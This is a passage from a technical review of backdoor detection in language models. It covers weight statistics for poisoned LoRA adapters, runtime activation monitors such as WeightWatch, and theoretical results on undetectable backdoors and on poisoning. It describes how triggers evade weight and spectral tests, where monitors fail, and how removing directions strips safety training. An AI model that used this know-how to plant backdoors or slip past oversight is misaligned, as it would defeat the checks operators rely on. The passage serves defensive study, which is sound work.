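A fair test compares clean and poisoned adapters trained with the same settings. Lelle (2026) did this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, training adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to detect prompt injection (inputs that try to hijack a model). The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the poisoned models label such inputs as harmless. All adapters had the same task, rank, learning rate and number of training steps. The 30 poisoned adapters differed from the four clean ones only in having 15 to 24 poisoned examples added to the 546 clean training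 examples.

One statistic separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones perfectly. Lelle computed the norm of the change to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these norms. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) for clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for poisoned ones. A difference in recipe can't explain this result, and chance is unlikely to, even though Lelle tried 19 statistics. But the gap between the groups is only 1%, and the threshold is based on four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four.

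The statistic may also respond to something other than a working backdoor. Adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples all exceeded the clean range, although their triggers did not work. The one with 10 poisoned examples scored 1.113, while adapters with 20, whose triggers worked about 73% of the time, averaged 1.085. An auditor might want to catch failed attacks, but ordinary labelling mistakes might raise the statistic too. The poisoned examples were also wrongly labelled, and the experiment included no adapters trained with ordinary labelling mistakes but without a trigger.

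Changing the training recipe affected the score much more than poisoning did. Clean adapters of rank 32 scored 1.255 to 1.281, so the rank-16 threshold flagged all of them. At rank 8, the same threshold missed every poisoned adapter. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but a supplier may not disclose the learning rate or training length.

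The most useful feature can differ between collections. In Lelle's adapters, norms worked best and concentration was close to useless, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. This is probably because norms vary widely between tasks, which would hide a small increase from poisoning in a mixed collection but not in one built around a single task.

A better training set would pair each backdoored adapter with a clean control that differs only in its answers to prompts containing the trigger, as in Bulut's experiments. Training settings such as rank and learning rate would vary from pair to pair, so the detector would learn to ignore them.

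### Larger models

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same task and recipe, and the AUC of the best statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65. None of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70. The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model. Ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 85%, compared with 2% in the smaller model.

At 7 billion parameters, variation between random seeds hid the signal. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation at 7 billion. Adapters trained from one seed scored low whether clean or poisoned, and those from another scored high. An auditor doesn't know which seed a supplier used, so they can't correct for this.

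The two AUCs are not strictly comparable, because 12 of the 19 poisoned adapters for the larger model were trained on 10 or fewer poisoned examples, while those for the smaller model were trained on at least 15. But the signal also disappeared in the larger model when the number of poisoned examples was 15 for both. The statistic then averaged 3% above the clean mean in the smaller model and equalled the clean mean in the larger one.

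This result comes from one pair of models and one task, so it does not establish that every weight detector fails at 7 billion parameters. Z-PEFT did well on a model of that size, using many more features and hundreds of training adapters. On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked for the small Qwen model also failed (AUC 0.56), while four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a useless statistic has a one in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters highest, so a few perfect scores among 19 statistics are weak evidence.

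The TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion about complete models. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that computes norms, singular values and simple statistics of the weights and feeds them to a standard classifier. Its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in one of three malware rounds. It also occasionally misclassified models with high confidence. Its cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors, was 0.97 in that malware round, whereas answering "50%" for every model would have given a better score of 0.69.

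When the dataset and trigger type were fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, especially if its main task is easy. They also warn that size was not the only difference. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and different architectures are not strictly comparable. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did better as models grew.

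They also examined how much detectors of all kinds depended on the training recipe. Many detectors worked on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. In some rounds, detectors also did worse on less reliable backdoors. In one language-model round, four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

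### Ten poisoned adapters among 10,000

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has 10,000 adapters and 10 are poisoned. A detector that catches 95% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 9.5 poisoned adapters and 100 clean ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The table compares this detector with a stricter one and with one whose AUC is 0.94, the same as Z-PEFT's average on new attacks. The last two rows are calculated on the assumption that clean and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with equal spread.

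| Detector | Poisoned adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| AUC of 0.94, set to 1% false alarms | 4.7 | 100 | 4% |
| AUC of 0.94, set to 95% detection | 9.5 | 2,750 | 0.3% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1% would require testing it on about 3,000 clean adapters, as varied as those on the hub, without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 150 clean adapters across three models. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test a usable threshold, because their accuracy figures rely on knowing how many test adapters were poisoned.

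A weight detector can still help decide which adapters to run for behavioural testing. Testing 110 flagged adapters takes far less work than testing 10,000. If the behavioural test also caught 95% of backdoors with a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the weight detector's, about nine poisoned adapters and one clean one would remain flagged. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both methods might flag a clean adapter trained for an unusual task.

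Lelle tried a behavioural test that adds about 20 phrases to the inputs and checks whether any of them changes the answers unusually often. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model also correctly classified the few adapters tested for Qwen 7B and Llama 1B. But the test needs a phrase that resembles the trigger. When Lelle used a different trigger and removed similar phrases from the list, the test no longer separated backdoored adapters from clean ones.

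## Checking inputs while the model runs

If a backdoor survives every earlier check, its trigger will eventually appear in a user's input. The operator then has an activation produced by the trigger itself, which someone auditing only the weights lacks. A single activation has no useful spectrum, so the operator has to compare it with directions taken from the weights, the spread of activations on trusted inputs, or the activations of neighbouring tokens.

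### Watching the directions that fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor called WeightWatch, which takes its directions from the weight difference. In each layer, it uses the top 20 left singular vectors of the difference for each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each of these 40 directions.

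The operator first runs ordinary traffic through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine seen for each direction. Suppose one direction's cosines run from −0.10 to 0.15. If a later input contains a token with a cosine of 0.30, the monitor flags the input because that value is outside the range. The operator doesn't need an example of the trigger or a guess about what the backdoor does.

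If n − 1 benign inputs set each of t ranges, a new benign input from the same source triggers a false alarm with probability at most 2t/n. For each range, all n inputs are equally likely to have the highest value, so the new input exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability, and adding these probabilities over all t ranges gives the bound.

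For the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, this guarantee is weak. WeightWatch skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, 2,320 in total. With 45,000 calibration inputs, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, partly because an unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once, and the bound counts each one separately. The monitor also ignores cosines that fall outside a range by less than 0.01.

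The table shows results for backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The two detection columns give the share of triggered inputs flagged before the model starts its answer and by the time it finishes. The model in the last row was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings, and the attacker had poisoned those ratings.

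| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Before the answer | By the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adapter | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adapter | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Adapter | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adapter | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.2% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
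| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The false alarm rate also stayed low on text unlike the calibration traffic, at no more than 0.4% on a standard set of exam questions. But at a rate of 0.5%, a system that receives a million harmless requests a day would still raise 5,000 false alarms daily.

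Detection was weakest in the third row. Two of that model's three trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary traffic, so Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that calibration inputs containing them had already widened the ranges. When they retrained the model with three invented words, detection before the answer rose from 27% to 53%. Detection by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, so contaminated calibration data can't be the whole explanation.

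The monitor's performance also depends on how the backdoor was trained. An earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, often wrote incoherent text. On those models, the monitor caught only 56% of completions for the trigger that needs two words together, compared with 100% on models retrained with rebuilt data. Half of the 1,252 examples in the rebuilt training set contained the trigger, so a rarer trigger might not reach the top directions. The results of Petrowitsch and colleagues have the same limit.

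Some of the monitor's success may come from recognising the trigger rather than the backdoor. In the models with all weights fine-tuned, the monitor flagged every input containing the single-word trigger after 100 training steps, but the backdoors only started to work reliably after about 250. The study had no harmless controls trained on the same words to rule this out.

In the published algorithm, the monitor widens the range to include each input it flags, so a second prompt with the same trigger could pass. A deployed version would be safer if it widened the range only after someone had confirmed that the flagged input was harmless.

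### Comparison with other monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with BEAT, which needs no access to the weights. BEAT attaches the user's input to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, as it would if the input contained a trigger. On the five models with poisoned RLHF, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered inputs at a 2% false alarm rate, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. Harmless inputs can also stop the model from refusing, which is a problem for BEAT. For example, if the user's input asks for a summary of the passage above, the model summarises the harmful request instead of refusing it.

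They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the top eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. These directions separated triggered from untriggered prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10, as the detection threshold for spikes would predict. This is a serious problem for live monitoring, where the first triggered input may be the only one. In the same model, a single direction from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly. It was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a monitor that kept only the top few directions would have missed it.

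Detection was less consistent when the behaviour covered a topic instead of a fixed string. The researchers tested three models that other teams had trained to forget or withhold something, and treated questions about that material as the inputs the monitor should flag. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter and 95% of those involving harmful requests, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security.

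### Removing a direction instead of rejecting the input

An operator can also let a flagged input through and remove the suspicious component. If u is the direction and a the activation, the next layer receives

a − (a·u)u.

This makes the activation perpendicular to u, and the model continues without whatever it had written along that direction.

Removing flagged directions can also remove safety training, because the weight difference contains everything fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan did this to a model trained to produce nonsense when asked for harmful content, and started each answer with a sentence agreeing to help. The model then complied with 82% of harmful requests, whereas an attack that only supplied the start of the answer never succeeded. In the model trained to forget hazardous biology, removing flagged directions restored about 77% of the test score lost in that training.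 An operator should therefore find out what a direction does before removing it automatically.

### What the traffic has to contain

Auditors can also use WeightWatch. They run a large collection of conversations through the model and read the ones that produce the most extreme cosine for each direction. Using a million conversations, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions in OLMo, Qwen and Llama that responded to requests for prompts for the text-to-image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of a sample from it concerned Midjourney.

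This kind of audit works only if the traffic contains the behaviour, and a secret string is unlikely to turn up even in a million ordinary conversations. Monitoring, by contrast, needs calibration traffic that doesn't contain the trigger, because a trigger there widens the range and hides later uses.

Failing to find a direction for a topic is also weak evidence that the training data lacked that topic. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled OLMo data concerned politics, but a keyword search of the directions' descriptions found no political ones. Many descriptions were also vague, because one direction often responded to several unrelated kinds of text. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, acknowledge that their method assumes singular vectors are the right units to analyze and can't handle superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping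 directions.

### Distance from clean activations

Without a base model, an operator can ask how far a new activation lies from trusted ones. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If clean activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the squared distance of an activation a is

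D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) = (v₁·(a − μ))²/λ₁ + (v₂·(a − μ))²/λ₂ + …

D² is the ordinary squared distance after whitening. A displacement of 20 along a direction with variance 100 adds 4 to D², while a displacement of 1 along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 100. The score is therefore most sensitive to displacements along directions in which clean data barely vary.

Measuring an input's components along the low-variance directions of clean data seemed a promising way to catch adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to make a model misbehave. The attacker chooses the change for its effect on the output, so it need not resemble natural variation. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported that adversarial images had unusually large components along these directions. The following year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that this was not a general property of adversarial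 images. On handwritten digits, the effect came from pixels near the border, which are almost always blank in clean images but which the attacks had changed.

The distance can also miss a large shift along a single direction. With 512 coordinates and Gaussian activations, D² averages 512 for clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 32. Displacing an input by five clean standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to D², less than one standard deviation of its normal variation. A monitor that checked that direction separately, as WeightWatch does with its own directions, would easily detect the shift.

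Estimating Σ from a limited sample causes false alarms. The smallest sample eigenvalues are too small, and dividing by them makes new inputs look too distant. If the operator estimates Σ from 5,000 clean inputs, those inputs have an average squared distance of exactly 512, but new clean inputs average about 570. A threshold that only 1% of the original inputs exceed would flag about a third of new clean ones. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold with clean inputs that were not used to estimate Σ.

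Investors face the same instability when they invert a correlation matrix. Their remedy is to add a constant to every eigenvalue, which is less suitable here because it weakens the test in the low-variance directions it is meant to check. Adding 0.1 would steady the estimate, but the displacement of 1 along the direction with variance 0.01 would then add about 9 to D² instead of 100.

A simpler distance measure has performed poorly on language models. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how much each prompt's activation differed between the base model and the backdoored one, and flagged the prompts with the largest differences. They set the threshold to flag about 2% of ordinary prompts, then tested harmful requests with and without the trigger on the five models trained with poisoned RLHF.

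| Model | Harmful requests with the trigger flagged | Harmful requests without it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% |

In three of the models, the trigger made a harmful request look less unusual. Fine-tuning had trained these models both to refuse harmful requests and to comply when the trigger appeared, and a single distance adds up both changes. The Mahalanobis distance weights directions differently, but it is also a single number, so it might also fail to separate the two changes.

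Jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, are hard to detect by their distance from clean data. Some contain strange strings of characters that might place them far from that data, but there is no obvious reason why jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences would be far from it. A harmless question in a rare language might be. Real chat logs, including those used to calibrate WeightWatch, also contain jailbreaks, so an operator who treats past traffic as clean will calibrate the monitor to accept them.

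### The spectrum of a moving window

A series of tokens has a spectrum, and *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) follows it while a model writes its answer. The method is designed to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and inputs from an unfamiliar domain, not tampering.

At each step, EigenTrack joins a token's activations from several layers into one vector. It stacks the vectors of the most recent tokens into a matrix, computes the eigenvalues, and reduces them to 22 features. These include the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring ones, the spectral entropy, and two measures of distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law. One of these measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount the eigenvalues would have to move to match the law. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, takes the features in sequence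 and outputs a probability of failure.

The Marchenko-Pastur law does not describe such a matrix well. With 50 tokens and eight layers of 4,096 coordinates each, γ is about 655. Independent noise with variance 1 would give 50 eigenvalues between about 605 and 708, and all the others would be zero. The actual matrix won't have 50 nearly equal eigenvalues, because successive tokens in a sentence depend too strongly on one another. The size of the distance from the law therefore can't be read as a significance level, but the distance can still be a useful feature, and EigenTrack's network learns how to use it from labelled examples.

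The best version detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.94 and unfamiliar inputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.96 on language and vision-language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Detection was close to chance after the first few generated tokens and levelled off after about 32, so an operator could stop a bad answer early.

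These figures are less impressive because of how the researchers built the labels. For the hallucination test, each model received a passage with either its proper question or an unrelated one. The researchers labelled answers to proper questions as factual and answers to unrelated ones as hallucinated, and another language model checked them. A classifier could do well by detecting that the question did not fit the passage, whether or not the answer was false. The other test used general-knowledge questions as familiar inputs and questions on European law as unfamiliar ones. Since the network trained on labelled examples of both, it may have learned only to recognise legal text.

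Simpler methods did nearly as well as EigenTrack on unfamiliar inputs. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, EigenTrack scored 0.924, and a cosine-distance baseline scored 0.920 without training on any unfamiliar examples. EigenTrack's advantage was larger on the 1-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.855 and 0.819.

### Do failures look more like noise or less?

Ettori and colleagues expect a failing model's activations to lose structure and drift towards the Marchenko-Pastur law. Their plots partly support this, since hallucinated answers had higher entropy and a smaller distance from the law. But the same answers had larger leading eigenvalues, which the researchers interpret as variance concentrating in a few directions.

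*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), a thesis that expands on this work, contains both accounts. One passage describes failing activations as increasingly alike in all directions. Another describes hallucinations and unfamiliar inputs as adding correlated, low-rank changes, which would create spikes. The disagreement is therefore within one line of work rather than between independent groups.

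The measurements could be compatible despite the conflicting explanations. Suppose normal activations have eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, and failing ones have 10, 5 and 5. The largest eigenvalue rises from 8 to 10, but its share of the total falls from 80% to 50%, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.04. Both changes occur because the total variance has doubled. Hallucinated answers also had a higher median eigenvalue, which is consistent with an increase in total variance. If that increase explains the results, the larger leading eigenvalues are not evidence of concentration, and dividing each eigenvalue by the total would show this.

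Other evidence suggests that whether hallucinations look more or less random than correct answers depends on the task. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) builds a matrix from the attention between tokens and compares the gaps between its eigenvalues with the random-matrix prediction. Correct answers matched the prediction better than hallucinated ones on four question-answering datasets, but the relationship reversed on two sets of mathematics problems. "Closer to random" therefore has no fixed meaning for a monitor. These results do not directly contradict EigenTrack, because the matrices differ and structured matrices can also pass a gap test, as stock correlations showed.

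Khazem's score can be computed without labelled examples and had an average AUC of 0.71 across six models and six datasets. But the operator needs labelled answers to learn whether a high or low score indicates failure on each task. If every dataset had an AUC of 0.71 when the score was read in the better direction, a monitor that used the question-answering direction for all six would have an AUC of 0.29 on the two mathematics datasets and an average of 0.57.

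A classifier can learn the direction from labelled data, and Khazem's averaged 0.76. Its reported transfer to other models is harder to believe, because on one mathematics set a classifier trained on a single model averaged 0.84 on five other models, while classifiers trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.68.

An operator who doesn't know whether failures raise or lower a score can flag unusual values at both ends, but this catches fewer failures than a single threshold at the correct end. Suppose failures shift a normally distributed score by two standard deviations and the operator accepts a 1% false alarm rate. A threshold at the correct end catches 37% of failures, and thresholds at both ends catch 28%. A threshold at the wrong end catches fewer than one in 100,000.

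The direction of the change is even harder to establish for backdoors, because neither EigenTrack's tests nor Khazem's included a backdoored model, and an operator who could collect labelled triggered inputs would already know the trigger. WeightWatch doesn't require knowing the direction, because it flags cosines that fall either below or above its ranges.

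## Tampering that spectral tests cannot find

If the noise has variance 1, a spectral test cannot detect a tampered direction whose added variance θ is at most √γ, where γ is the number of coordinates divided by the number of samples. Collecting more activation samples lowers this limit, but a weight matrix has a fixed number of rows. If the rows of a square weight matrix were independent samples, γ would be 1, and any tampered direction with θ up to 1 would go undetected.

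A direction can also differ sharply from noise without extra variance. Suppose activations are standard normal along every direction except one, where they are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance is still 1 in every direction, so the true covariance matrix is the same as for pure noise. A histogram along that direction would reveal the structure, but the eigenvalues can't be used to find the direction.

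### Sparse directions

Eigenvalues also don't depend on which coordinates a direction uses. Suppose an auditor suspects that a hidden direction v has only k non-zero coordinates out of p, but doesn't know which ones. Sparse principal component detection is the problem of distinguishing n samples of pure noise, with covariance I, from n samples with covariance I + θvvᵀ.

Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, analysed an exhaustive test for this problem. For every set of k coordinates, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the matching k-by-k block of the sample covariance matrix, and then takes the highest value over all the sets. Leaving out constants, it succeeds once θ exceeds

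√(k log p / n),

and no test of any kind can do substantially better when k is well below √p. They also analysed an efficient test, which replaces the search with a convex optimisation problem. This needs θ to exceed

√(k² log p / n),

which is √k times as much.

A cruder test, which checks the variance of one coordinate at a time, has the same scaling as the efficient one and shows where the gap comes from. If v is spread evenly over k coordinates, the variance of each rises by only θ/k. Noise alone raises the largest of p sample variances about 2√(log p / n) above 1, so θ must be about k times that excess to be detected. The exhaustive test measures all of θ along v, so θ must exceed the largest noise value among roughly pᵏ sets, which is only about √k times the largest among p coordinates.

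The table gives the limits for 10,000 samples with 10,000 coordinates, again without constants for the two sparse tests.

| Non-zero coordinates k | Exhaustive test | Efficient sparse test | Ordinary eigenvalue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3.03 | 1.00 |

For a direction with ten non-zero coordinates and θ = 0.3, the exhaustive test needs about 1,000 samples, the efficient sparse test about 10,000 and the ordinary eigenvalue test about 111,000. With 100 non-zero coordinates, the efficient sparse test needs more samples than the ordinary one, so knowing that the direction is sparse no longer helps an auditor with limited computing power.

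These figures show how the limits scale, but they can't be used as cut-offs. The guarantees Berthet and Rigollet proved include factors of 15 and 23 and hold only for θ below 1. At this sample size, neither guarantee covers k = 10.

The exhaustive test is also too slow when the direction uses more than a handful of coordinates. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 coordinates from 10,000, and a computer that checked a billion billion sets per second would need nearly 90 million years to check them all. With k = 3 there are only 167 billion sets, which is manageable.

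### The planted clique assumption

A faster test might exist that nobody has found. Even approximating the exhaustive test's answer is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, but an auditor's matrix is mostly random, and random cases can be much easier than the worst ones. Berthet and Rigollet therefore linked the problem to one that researchers believe is hard on random inputs.

Suppose that each pair among N people know each other with probability 1/2. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else (a clique) then has roughly 2 log₂ N members, or about 27 for N = 10,000. Planting a clique means picking K people at random and introducing them all to one another. A planted clique of 50 would be detectable in principle, because chance almost never produces one that large. But the known polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of N, need K to be on the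 order of √N, which is 100 here. The planted clique assumption is that no polynomial-time method can detect cliques whose size grows more slowly than √N.

Berthet and Rigollet showed how to quickly turn a planted clique problem into a sparse detection problem. A fast test that clearly beat the efficient limit would therefore also detect planted cliques that are assumed to be undetectable by any fast test. Their proof applies to tests that must work for a broad family of noise distributions, so a better fast test might still exist for Gaussian noise alone.

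Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, largely closed this gap. Under the planted clique assumption, their hardness result matches the efficient limit for Gaussian data at every level of sparsity, up to logarithmic factors, in a version of the problem that lets k and θ vary slightly. They also showed that very sparse directions remain hard to detect under a weaker assumption. Even if fast methods could find cliques as small as about N^0.3, the efficient limit would still hold for k below about n^0.1. For 10,000 samples, n^0.1 is only 2.5. These theorems describe what happens as matrices grow, so they don't prove that any particular matrix is hard to test.

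The evidence for the planted clique assumption is indirect. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for finding cliques of size below √N, and researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail there. One family is tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, and *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) also puts the threshold for these tests near √N. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refutes a general rule for inferring hardness from the failure of such polynomials. This weakens that part of the evidence but does not provide a fast way to find cliques.

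### Networks in which no test can find the tampering

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this kind of hardness to prove a limit on auditing. They call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell backdoored networks from clean ones, even with access to every weight and the training data. They proved that, if the planted clique assumption holds, such backdoors exist for a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian first-layer weights. Detecting the backdoor would mean solving a hard case of sparse principal component detection.

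The theorem covers every efficient test, whether or not it uses eigenvalues. Goldwasser and colleagues name the spectral signature method and SPECTRE among the tests that must fail. They proved a similar result for networks that apply a cosine to random features, this time assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. As in the ±1 example, a hidden direction has an unusual distribution, but its variance does not stand out.

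The first theorem is worded too broadly. It allows θ to be a constant for any k up to about √p, with the number of samples proportional to p, but Brennan and Bresler's result supports hardness only for θ up to about k/√n. With a million coordinates, a million samples and k = 50, that limit is about 0.05. At θ = 0.5, the crude test that checks one coordinate at a time should already detect the direction.

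Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It also applies to networks with many layers, under three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes, with far fewer outputs than inputs.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a bounded factor.
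- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Bogdanov and colleagues used total variation distance to measure how far apart the clean and tampered networks are. This distance is the largest possible difference between the share of tampered networks that a test flags and the share of clean ones. If r is the first layer's number of outputs divided by its number of inputs, the distance is at most about √r, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. If the constant were 1, the bound for r = 1/10,000 would be about 0.03, including the logarithmic factor, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of clean networks could catch at most about 4% of tampered ones. They also found an efficient test that beats guessing by an amount on the order of √r, so the bound is close to the best possible.

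This undetectability doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues need lattice assumptions only to show that only the trainer can exploit the weakness. Unlike the backdoors discussed so far, this tampering lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input that gives almost the same output.

### What the theorems assume

Both results assume that the adversary controls the weights directly, and that the auditor knows how clean weights are distributed but has no clean copy of the network. They don't cover an auditor who can subtract a trusted base model's weights.

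These results also apply only to unusual networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues work only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues' result allows more layers but still requires an untrained, random first layer, whereas developers usually train every layer of a language model. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture that detection is also difficult in modern image networks, and argue that an eigenvalue above the noise edge could just as well come from a learned feature as from tampering.

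Other tests may still detect tampering even though eigenvalues are hard to interpret. A formal proof that every test will fail would require a description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

A client can sometimes defend against a backdoor that cannot be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This would suit a client who is only renting computing power, but not one who relies on the supplier to design the training. They also analyse a way to neutralise backdoors without finding them, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the network's answers. This works only if the trigger changes the input by less than a known amount, and stronger noise makes the answers less accurate.

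### Whether poisoning can hide a trigger

Many attackers can't set weights directly and have to rely on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral defences had already caught it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues more generally that poisoning can't create a trigger rule that is easy to install but computationally infeasible to reconstruct.

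In this argument, a backdoor is a rule V that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The attacker labels m examples according to V and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so its behaviour accurately classifies inputs according to V. The training procedure has therefore learned V from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn V equally well. So if no efficient procedure can learn V, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

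The reconstructed rule is wrong as often as the backdoor is. If a backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, both are wrong 3% of the time.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. The table gives the average of the accuracies on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing would score 50%. The first two rows show the range across the models, and the other rows show the mean.

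| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In the second row, the backdoored models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but could not apply the rule to new ones. This fits the argument, although it shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short to be cryptographically secure, so a different algorithm might learn it.

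The proof is convincing, but its main assumption, that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, is hard for an auditor to meet. Someone with hundreds of these examples already knows that the model has a backdoor. If the trigger is a random string of 12 lowercase letters, the rule is easy to learn from a few triggered inputs, but an auditor guessing at random would have about 10¹⁷ strings to try. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to find, and claims only that reconstruction is no harder than installation once the defender has examples.

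Kaneko also tested whether a defender could generate the examples, using an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and the model's own responses as labels. When the trigger required one or two strings together, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The test gave the defender a further advantage, because the search method was given the attacker's planted response in advance.

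Reconstruction is a different task from detection, and Kaneko's theorem does not concern eigenvalues. Even if a trigger is learnable, its spike can fall below the detection threshold, as might happen with 250 poisoned documents among 25 million. The theorem also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule.

Khilar's method recovered trigger words from weight differences. This result is better read as separate evidence that some poisoned triggers are recoverable, at least in small models, than as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, which is how Khilar presents it. Khilar used no labelled triggers and recovered one piece of each trigger phrase, while Kaneko's proof starts from labelled triggers and reconstructs the whole rule. Khilar also found that an attacker who controls the training objective can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.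 Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out such an attacker, because it assumes that the secret rule influences training only through the labels.
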